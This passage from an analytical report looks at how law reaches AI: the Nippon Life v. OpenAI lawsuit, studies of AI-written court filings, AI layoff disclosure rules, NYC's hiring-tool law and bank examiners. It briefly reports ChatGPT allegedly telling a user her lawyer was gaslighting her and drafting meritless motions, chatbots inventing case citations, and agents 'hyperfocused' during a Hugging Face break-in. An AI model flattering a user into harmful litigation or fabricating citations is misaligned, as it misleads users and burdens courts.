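Utah permits mental health chatbots on certain conditions, so one with good evidence behind it has a legal way to operate there, unlike in Illinois. Utah's approach doesn't solve the problem of general chatbots, because their makers have no reason to seek an exemption from a rule that doesn't cover them.

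## Legal services

Nobody approves a chatbot's legal answers in advance either. Some legal work goes before a judge, though, and courts see every document people file and can punish them for filing false ones. AI therapy has no similar check. But most legal advice, like most contracts and wills, never reaches a court, and people who do go to court may not have a lawyer.

### What counts as practising law

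Every US jurisdiction reserves the practice of law for licensed attorneys, according to Pierga's *GPT, Esquire* (2026). Definitions of legal practice are very broad. Illinois's 1933 definition, which the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes in a lawsuit against OpenAI, covers preparing court papers, drafting legal documents of all kinds and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), says the usual definition is simply what lawyers do.

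Courts have mostly let people sell general legal information but not advice on a particular customer's situation. In 1967 a court convicted a non-lawyer of a misdemeanour for publishing a bestselling guide to estate planning, but the conviction was overturned on free-speech grounds. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court ruled that LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms from customers' answers, wasn't practising law. A chatbot is harder to classify because it can explain what a settlement is and then tell a user whether to accept hers.

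People may also do their own legal work. According to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Congress in 1789 gave people the right to represent themselves in federal court, or appear "pro se", before it proposed the Bill of Rights. Corporations generally don't have this right and must use a lawyer.

The right to represent oneself in court leaves a large gap in this control. The clerk checks who signed a document, so an individual who signs her own complaint meets the requirement even if software wrote all of it. AI can therefore do all of a lawyer's drafting for an individual, but a company still needs a lawyer for every appearance.

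### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits through her employer's policy with Nippon Life until the insurer ended them in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a settlement that gave up all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means she couldn't bring it again.

A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, in which she argued that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. She followed it with 21 more motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the case, finding that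 she simply had second thoughts about settling.

By then she had filed another suit against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon Life as a defendant. The insurer counts 44 motions and similar papers in that case, plus 14 requests that the court accept facts as established. One of those requests cited a court decision that doesn't exist.

On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life sued OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, in federal court in Chicago. It makes three claims:

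1. **Interference with a contract.** Nippon Life says that OpenAI knew about the settlement, because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT, and still helped her break it.
2. **Abuse of process.** It accuses Dela Torre of using court procedures to harass the company, and OpenAI of helping her do so.
3. **Unlicensed practice of law.** It says that OpenAI gives legal advice and drafts court papers through ChatGPT without a licence.

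The insurer wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

The third claim relies on Illinois's Attorney Act, which bars any "person" from practising law without a licence. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, considers that law the obvious fit for a company with a chatbot, but Nippon Life didn't include it. The omission probably makes the claim harder to win, because the Attorney Act was written for unlicensed individuals.

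In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, and that users are responsible for misusing it, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). It also argued that software which predicts the next word can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not the software, and that OpenAI is responsible for its product and showed its intent in how it trained the model. The insurer also cited OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

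Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because the company also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. These positions seem compatible to the extent that ChatGPT resembles a book of legal forms, which can help people without having any intentions. But unlike a book of forms, ChatGPT can read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that her lawyer is manipulating her.

Intent also matters less to the licensing claim. Kalish notes that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law, even with good intentions. The weakness in Nippon Life's claim is that the company was never ChatGPT's client. Licensing laws mainly protect the people who receive bad advice, and Dela Torre, who received this advice, isn't suing.

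In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), the lawyer Eran Kahana argues that the court should treat the case as one about a defective product. It would then ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with a reasonable alternative design, such as a system that always refuses to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation. The court would not have to decide whether software can practise law. But such a chatbot would also refuse to tell a tenant that her eviction notice was invalid.

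Since October 29, 2025, OpenAI's terms have barred users from using its services for tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Bloomberg Government reports that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request afterwards, and OpenAI said ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed.

The case was still pending in October 2026, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. Even if Nippon Life won completely, the ruling would be one federal trial judge's reading of Illinois law, which wouldn't bind other judges or apply in other US states.

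### How much of what courts receive is AI-written

Two studies published in 2026 looked for AI-written text in federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check a random sample of 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

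Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write them. At that error rate, almost all of the 36 complaints flagged in 2026 were correctly identified. An earlier evaluation found that Pangram misses between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI-written text. The main uncertainty is the small sample, which gives the 18% figure for 2026 a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

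The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably too few written by self-represented litigants. Kalish puts the share of AI-written filings among self-represented litigants at 18%, but the true figure could be considerably higher.

*The New Pro Se* (2026) covers only self-represented plaintiffs. It scored 12,842 complaints on three features typical of AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored high, so the study measures the increase over that baseline. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points. The increase was 10.3 points with a stricter cutoff and 15.4 with a looser one. This method can estimate a trend, but a judge can't use it to determine whether AI wrote a particular complaint.

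Self-representation has risen at the same time. Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers took part in about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, for nearly two decades, and in 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to more than 41,000, while the number in which both sides had lawyers hardly changed. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, and was almost absent from complex fields like patents.

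AI probably caused much of the increase in self-representation, although Shah and Levy acknowledge that they can't prove causation. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they rely on detection software and ignore other causes, such as the economy. However, the 11% share hardly changed during the Great Recession, which makes an economic explanation less likely. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares other cases with petitions from prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots, in the same 89 court districts. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends.

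There is little sign that AI has helped self-represented litigants win. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases resolved within six months, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. *The New Pro Se* found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints flagged for AI use and 53.6% of the others, with no significant difference in win rates. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so the gap in dismissals doesn't show that AI made their complaints worse.

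### How courts have responded

Courts have mostly punished false statements rather than the use of AI. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court fined a self-represented litigant $10,000 over invented case law, and a federal court in Michigan fined another litigant $2,900. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago declined to punish a man it suspected of the same thing, but reminded litigants that "accuracy and honesty matter".

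Some courts have banned AI altogether, but such a ban would be hard to enforce fairly with a detector. At an error rate of one in 800, a detector applied to 41,000 self-represented cases a year would wrongly flag about 50 people, and it wouldn't show whether anyone's claim was good. Checking citations is a better test, because a judge can look up whether a cited case exists.

Judges can also order someone who files abusively to get permission before filing anything else, which amounts to prior approval for one person. Rising workloads give them more reason to use this power. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than before ChatGPT. Entries per case with a lawyer also rose, by 23%.

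Other courts have started offering AI tools themselves. Alaska's court system worked with a legal technology company on a chatbot for people without lawyers, and a federal court district in New York has a virtual assistant that explains procedures.

### DoNotPay and Upsolve

DoNotPay, which sold consumers help with parking tickets and other disputes, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In early 2023 its founder planned to have AI feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, but dropped the plan after bar officials threatened him with prosecution. Officials could easily have stopped him in a courtroom.

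The penalty came from the Federal Trade Commission, which also polices deceptive advertising. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. In a settlement announced in September 2024, the company agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the product's limits and stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional. It could still sell the software. As with AI therapy apps, the rule applied to the company's claims about its product, which the maker of a general chatbot doesn't need to make.

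Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted trained volunteers who weren't lawyers to help New Yorkers sued over debts, for free, by explaining how to fill in the form that answers the lawsuit. Many people sued over debts never answer, and they usually lose automatically. New York's rules on unauthorized practice of law made the volunteers' advice illegal, so Upsolve sued before offering it.

In 2022 a federal judge found that the rules probably violated the volunteers' freedom of speech and stopped New York from enforcing them against the programme. An appeals court threw out that order in September 2025 because the judge had applied too strict a test, and sent the case back.

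*Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court's later decision on counsellors' speech, may not help Upsolve much, because New York's rule restricts who may do the work, as North Carolina's surveying law does. A win for Upsolve would give AI companies a useful precedent, but a court could still distinguish a trained volunteer from software used by millions.

### Utah and Arizona

Most US states also bar anyone but lawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its fees. A software company therefore can't simply hire attorneys, combine them with its AI and sell the result as legal advice.

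Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021. Firms with non-lawyer owners need a licence and a lawyer responsible for compliance. The state had licensed more than 100 by 2025, including one owned by the accounting company KPMG. Lawyers still have to provide the legal advice in these firms, though a separate Arizona licence allows paraprofessionals to handle some cases.

Utah went further in 2020, when its Supreme Court set up a regulatory sandbox that can waive both the ownership ban and the rules on unauthorized practice. This sandbox is separate from Utah's later one for medical AI. An approved company can have non-lawyers or software give legal advice, and must report data for detecting harm to customers. Reported complaints have been rare, but the companies supply the data, and customers often can't recognise bad legal advice. Utah later tightened its entry requirements,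 and the number of participants fell.

Neither reform has produced a large market in advice from software alone. Most approved companies still use lawyers. A specialist company has to apply, report and pay fees to compete with general chatbots whose makers do none of this, so a sandbox is worth much less than it was in 2020.

### Law firms' own use

A law firm doesn't need permission to use AI, because a law licence rarely restricts which tools a lawyer can use. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they must understand an AI system's risks, protect clients' confidential information and review its output before relying on it. In federal court, the lawyer who signs a document vouches for its contents. In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing fake cases that ChatGPT had generated.

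This duty hasn't stopped lawyers from adopting AI quickly. In the American Bar Association's survey, the share of lawyers using it rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Thomson Reuters found that 26% of legal organisations were using generative AI in 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Clio, which sells software to law firms, reported that 79% of legal professionals used AI in 2024. The surveys probably differ because a lawyer can use a chatbot at a firm that hasn't adopted one. These figures are at least a year old, and use is very likely higher now.

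Clients can restrict a law firm's use of AI more directly than a bar association does. Zhang and colleagues note that some corporate clients forbid it in their instructions to outside lawyers, and that firms may need consent before putting confidential information into an AI system. In their model, a client allows AI if the expected benefit, b, is at least as large as the expected loss, ρv, where v is the value of the matter and ρ is how much the client worries about errors and leaks. The client therefore permits AI on matters worth up to b/ρ. If AI would save $20,000 and the client expects to lose 1% of the matter's value, the client allows AI on matters worth up to $2 million.

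The model predicts that the most expensive firms have less to gain from AI because they handle the most valuable matters. Consistent with this, firms with lower revenue per lawyer report stronger AI integration, though other differences between firms may also explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues work for micro1, which publishes legal-AI benchmarks.

AI's remaining mistakes also limit what firms can delegate to it. In an October 2026 test of AI agents on long legal tasks, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of them. A lawyer can still save time by correcting a flawed draft, but a litigant without legal training may not notice its errors.

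Lawyers may also be able to offer more confidentiality. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that documents a criminal defendant had made with a consumer version of Claude weren't protected from prosecutors, partly because no lawyer had directed him to use it. On the same day, a judge in Michigan protected a woman's ChatGPT materials because she was acting as her own lawyer.

### Who gains from the restrictions

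Zhang and colleagues also model an individual's choice between hiring a lawyer, going to court alone and dropping the claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone without a lawyer wins 20% of the time and spends $4,000 worth of effort on drafting. People with claims worth less than about $16,700 will drop them, and everybody else will hire a lawyer. If AI cuts the drafting effort to $1,000, people with claims worth between $5,000 and $22,500 will represent themselves.

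People with claims below $16,700 gain access to a court they would otherwise not have used. People with larger claims stop paying a lawyer, accepting a lower chance of winning to save money, so they also gain if they judge their chances correctly. Dela Torre's story suggests that some people misjudge their chances, and a chatbot that encourages them makes the problem worse.

Consumer protection is the best argument for restricting legal AI. A client can sue a lawyer for malpractice or report her to the bar, but OpenAI's terms make it difficult to sue over a chatbot's advice. Bad advice also costs the opposing party money, as it did Nippon Life, and makes other litigants wait longer for a judge.

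Lawyers also benefit from less competition. Kalish writes that in the mid-1800s some US states let almost anyone practise law, and that attorneys later faced new competition from corporations that did legal work. Illinois passed its ban on corporate legal services in that period. Large companies have a different interest, since they face fewer claims when their opponents can't afford legal help. An insurer brought the leading case against OpenAI, and no ChatGPT user is a party to it.

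The evidence supports punishing false citations and false advertising more than it supports a ban on legal advice from chatbots. A ban would prevent some bad lawsuits, but it would also deny help to debtors who only need to know which box to tick. As with AI therapy, enforcing a ban would mean monitoring private conversations, while a court can check a citation in minutes.

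## Automation inside ordinary firms

Most employers can adopt AI as freely as law firms can. The permits that hold back robotaxis apply to companies that offer something to the public, so a company that uses software to match its own invoices with its orders needs no such permit. It can buy the software the way it buys printers, and sometimes the AI arrives in an update to a program its staff already use.

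Employers in the United States rarely need permission to cut the jobs either. They have to give advance notice of some large layoffs, but the agency that receives the notice can't block them. Union contracts and dismissal law can make the cuts harder, especially in Europe.

### Losing jobs without layoffs

Software usually takes over tasks rather than whole jobs. Suppose an accounts department has 100 employees, and a fifth of its staff leave each year to retire or work elsewhere. The company installs software that handles routine invoices, then stops hiring. The department shrinks to 80 people after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three, without the company dismissing anyone.

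Nobody could name the day software replaced these workers. The remaining staff keep their job titles but spend more of their time on disputed invoices. The company might also let a contract with a temp agency or foreign outsourcing firm lapse, in which case the lost jobs were never on its own payroll.

Payroll tax records would show a government that a company employs fewer people, but the records would look the same if the company had lost customers or moved the work abroad. To find out whether AI was the reason, the government has to ask the employer.

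### New York's checkbox

New York was the first US state to ask employers whether automation contributed to layoffs. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) law requires notice of large layoffs, generally 90 days ahead. In March 2025 the New York Department of Labor added a checkbox to the notice form for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Employers who tick the box must name the technology.

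Nearly a year later, the department had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting almost 28,300 workers, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None of the notices named AI. Employers gave reasons such as economic conditions, the end of a contract, bankruptcy or relocation. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, also reports that no notice cited AI in the first year. These counts don't cover notices filed since then.

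The form covers only large layoffs. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) gives the main thresholds as a layoff of at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the site's staff, or of at least 250 regardless of share. The accounts department that shrank from 100 people to 51 would not have triggered a notice.

### The cuts that companies announce

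Companies speak more freely about AI outside these forms. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. According to Giella, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 a year earlier.

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that total cuts fell by 41% over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. Cuts for reasons other than AI therefore halved, from about 1.12 million to 550,000, while those blamed on AI rose to 2.6 times their earlier level.

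Technology companies have announced the most job cuts of any industry this year, but in November the companies citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer goods. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for their industry and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Insurers do a lot of the paperwork that AI handles well, though not every insurer that cut jobs cited AI.

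A single company's announcement can make up much of a month's announced job cuts. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. Employers attributed 28% of all November's cuts, about 21,000 jobs, to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for a large part of those 21,000, although it will take four years to carry out.

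### Why the two counts differ

In the first 11 months of 2025, employers nationwide attributed about 5% of their announced job cuts to AI. At that rate, employers would have ticked the box for about 1,300 of the 28,300 New York workers.

This doesn't prove that employers hid anything, because a few large companies may account for most of the cuts blamed on AI. If one employer in 100 had cut jobs because of AI, the chance of finding none among 162 would be about 20%. If one in 20 had, the chance would be about one in 4,000. New York's count of zero is therefore good evidence that AI wasn't openly driving many of these layoffs, but weak evidence that it wasn't driving a few big ones.

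The two counts also measure different things. Challenger counts planned job cuts, which a company may make over several years by not replacing people who leave. New York's notices cover actual layoffs at particular sites.

Layoff announcements probably overstate AI's role. Investors would rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that its sales are weak or it hired too many people. Challenger records the reason the company gives and can't check whether the software does the work. Some companies have had to rehire people after the automation that replaced them failed.

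A company filing a notice with the labour department has the opposite incentive. Admitting that software replaced workers can bring bad publicity and a union dispute, with nothing to gain, while leaving the automation box empty carries little risk. New York changed the form without changing the statute, so employers may not know whether they have to answer. National Law Review adds that they may be unsure what counts as automation, or whether to include layoffs in which AI was only one factor. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

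The true figure may fall outside the range of the two counts. US employers have in recent years dismissed well over 1.5 million people a month, so announced cuts are a small fraction of the total, and neither count includes vacancies that companies leave unfilled because of AI. Unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026, which rules out mass job losses so far, but the rate would barely change if thousands of firms each hired a few fewer people.

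### Newer disclosure laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Employers will have to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure, and the state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary every quarter. The law keeps California's existing size thresholds, 60 days' notice and penalties, so it will improve the information about layoffs that employers already have to report, but it won't reveal any others.

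New York's AI Labor Information Act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on their use of AI. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), they would report how many workers AI displaced, how many hours it cut, how many jobs it created, and how many positions they chose not to refill because of it. The labour department would publish the results by industry, region and business size.

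The legislature passed the act in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had apparently neither signed nor vetoed it by early December. In November she decided on 61 other bills and vetoed 21 of them (Clark 2026, *Full list*). One of the vetoed bills would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Hochul thought it might violate free-speech protections (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). That objection seems weaker against a required report to a labour department than against a required message to customers.

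| Disclosure rule | Status in December 2026 | When an employer must report | Covers unfilled jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's checkbox | In use since March 2025 | Before a large layoff | No |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Before a large layoff | No |
| California's Senate Bill 951 | Takes effect in July 2027 | Before a large layoff, relocation or closure | No |
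| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Awaiting the governor | Every year | Yes |

In Congress, a Democratic and a Republican senator have proposed similar reports to the federal Department of Labor, but their bill hasn't passed.

The New York act covers the right information, but an honest employer might not be able to supply it. Suppose a firm leaves 20 positions unfilled in a year when it adopted AI, lost a customer and moved some work abroad. It could reasonably attribute none of the 20 to AI, or all of them. A dishonest employer has even more freedom to choose a figure, because nobody else reports it. People misreported this kind of information in the Danish tax experiment.

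None of these rules delays automation by more than a notice period that already existed. New York's proposed automation displacement protection act would delay it longer. According to National Law Review, employers would have to give affected workers 90 days of continued employment or equivalent wages, or a retraining programme, and tell them which tasks the software will do and who supplies it. Ninety days' pay for someone who earns $60,000 a year is about $15,000. If software does that person's job, the saving covers this cost within three months, so the bill would give workers time and money but probably wouldn't stop many companies from automating.

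### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has tried to regulate one kind of internal software more closely. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that score job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses one must do three things, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026):

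- hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities
- post a summary of the audit on its website
- tell candidates that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative

The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though it might lose a discrimination suit.

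Compliance looks very low even for hiring tools, which should be easier to regulate than invoice software because applicants are outsiders with a reason to complain. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and found 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications.

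Many of the missing companies may not have broken the law. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city interprets narrowly to mean that an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person. A company can decide that its recruiters have the last word and that the law therefore doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt.

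This also makes the published results hard to interpret. In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with worse results has a strong reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered. Gerchick and colleagues found in their larger collection that many applicants don't state their race or sex. They show that the ratios for many of the tools could fall below 0.8 once these applicants are included.

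The city also enforced the law poorly. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but in a New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025, 75% of test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

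This failure had little to do with the secrecy of office work, since the department was reviewing audits that companies had posted on their own websites. Its staff didn't use its enforcement workbook, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, though it could have. With better staff work, the department would have found more violations without any inspections.

The fines are large enough to matter if the city imposes them. At the maximum of $1,500 a day, a violation that lasted a year would cost $547,500. If the city detects one violation in 17, as it did among these companies, the average cost falls to about $32,000, even if it always imposes the maximum. The department has agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These changes could raise the chance of a fine for employers that post audits, but they will do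 less about employers that decide the law doesn't cover them.

### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required companies using AI in important decisions, including hiring and firing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies never had to comply with it, because the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May. The narrower replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly requires employers to tell people when an automated tool influences a decision about them, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review.

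The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor workers. Employers will have to inform the workers such a system affects and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

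Even after these rules take effect, they will not affect most internal automation, because they cover decisions about workers and not the replacement of workers. The AI Act's strictest workplace rules apply if a company uses AI to choose which of its ten invoice clerks to dismiss, but not if AI processes the invoices and the company dismisses all ten.

### The nurses at Montefiore

A licence may not protect workers better than disclosure does. Montefiore Medical Center, a hospital in the Bronx, laid off 12 registered nurses in July 2026. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, says that software from Datavant replaced them, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

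The nurses worked in utilization review, reading patients' records and showing insurers that treatment was medically necessary so that the insurers would pay. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, says the job also involved complex discussions of medication changes and discharge plans. Montefiore describes Datavant's product as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Montefiore also calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading", but doesn't specify which claims are wrong in the statement TechSpot quotes. It isn't clear how much of the nurses' work the software does and how much went to other staff.

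The disagreement over whether the work was clinical matters because a nursing licence reserves certain acts for nurses, not every job a hospital gives them. Regulators could penalise a hospital if its software gave patients injections or assessed their condition without a nurse. Arguing with an insurer about a bill is much harder to describe as nursing, even if nurses do it best. Some US states now require a person to take part when an insurer decides on coverage, but those laws don't require one on the hospital's side of the dispute.

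Licensing would probably have protected bedside nurses, at least for a while. But as in a surveying firm, it reserves certain tasks for licensed people without setting how many of them an employer needs. If software wrote up patients' charts, a hospital might need fewer nurses on each shift, even though all of them would still be licensed.

The licensing boards also have no obvious reason to intervene, because Montefiore, unlike the drone photographer and the whitening salons, wasn't taking customers from licence holders. The objections came from its own employees, who said the layoffs broke the contract they had won after a 41-day strike that winter. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), an article hostile to the union's leaders, argues that the contract never gave nurses meaningful protection against losing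 jobs to AI.

New York's checkbox probably wouldn't have recorded these layoffs either, because 12 people is less than half the number that triggers a notice. The public knows about them because the nurses' union contacted the press. Shuler says that when she and her colleagues returned from the strike, they found their workflows changed without explanation. About three months later, all 12 were told that they would lose their jobs in 45 days.

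## Rules that do reach inside firms

The Montefiore nurses could tell the press about the software, but they had no legal right to refuse it. Some workers do have that right, and in some industries an official can walk in and read the firm's records. Outsiders can't see most internal automation, so it does badly on the five conditions for enforcement, but a rule can get around this by relying on someone already inside the firm.

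### Examiners inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its examiners review each bank in full, on site, every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*. Some examiners have worked permanently inside the largest banks. American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks* reported that the agency decided in the 2010s to reduce their number and rotate the rest every five years. Banks must show examiners their internal records, and lying to an examiner is a federal crime.

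Examiners have long looked at the statistical models that banks use to approve loans or detect fraud. In April 2026 the OCC and two other federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on these models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice roughly as follows:

1. The bank keeps an inventory of its models.
2. Somebody validates each model, generally before the bank first uses it, by checking its design and comparing its predictions with what happened.
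3. Experts who are independent of the developers, and influential enough to force changes, criticise the model. The guidance calls this "effective challenge".
4. The bank monitors the model for as long as it uses it.

This resembles prior approval by the bank's own staff, but the new guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if bad modelling leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds most likely to take over clerical work. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised only a request for information about those.

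In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework suggests judging a system by the harm it could do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists steps a bank "may" take before deployment, such as documenting which systems an agent can access and when a person has to step in. None of this is compulsory. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the document to assess themselves.

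US guidance therefore demands very little of a bank's generative AI beyond what general banking law already requires, but examiners can still ask about it. By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and whether they had "kill switches", according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). Regulators have since added questions about Chinese technology and control over AI agents, as Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. The US states' own banking agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes a new set of questions for their examiners. Bank examiners learn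 far more this way than New York's labour department learns from its checkbox on layoff notices.

The best evidence that examiners change what firms do comes from an unplanned loss of examiners in the 1980s. When an office that supervised savings and loan associations moved from Little Rock to Dallas, 37 of its 48 supervision employees quit rather than relocate, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Two field agents were left to monitor almost 500 institutions. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that these institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and were more likely to fail. The 2017 version of their study compares these institutions with others elsewhere that were subject to identical regulations, so the difference came from the inspections.

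Those examiners were looking for bad loans, which AI can produce. They had no reason to object when a bank replaced clerks with reliable software, and today's examiners don't either. The OCC's framework lists the automation of manual work among AI's benefits. In August the OCC (2026) also told examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation, which makes it harder for them to criticise an undocumented AI system unless it threatens to lose money or breaks the law. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop these limits on examiners because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

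### Minimum crews and staffed checkouts

A staffing minimum protects jobs more directly than an inspection does, because it sets how many workers must be present. The best-known American example is the Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 rule on train crews. It requires at least two crew members on a train unless a one-person crew would be at least as safe, according to the Eleventh Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that upheld the rule in August. Before 2024, railroads could switch to one-person crews without notifying the agency, METRO Magazine reports. They now generally need special approval, and the public can comment on the request.

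The rule is easy to enforce because a train's engineer knows whether anyone else is on board. The engineers' union, BLET, supports the rule and thanked the Trump administration for defending it in court. A railroad that broke the rule would have to count on its engineers not reporting the violation, even though they have the most to lose.

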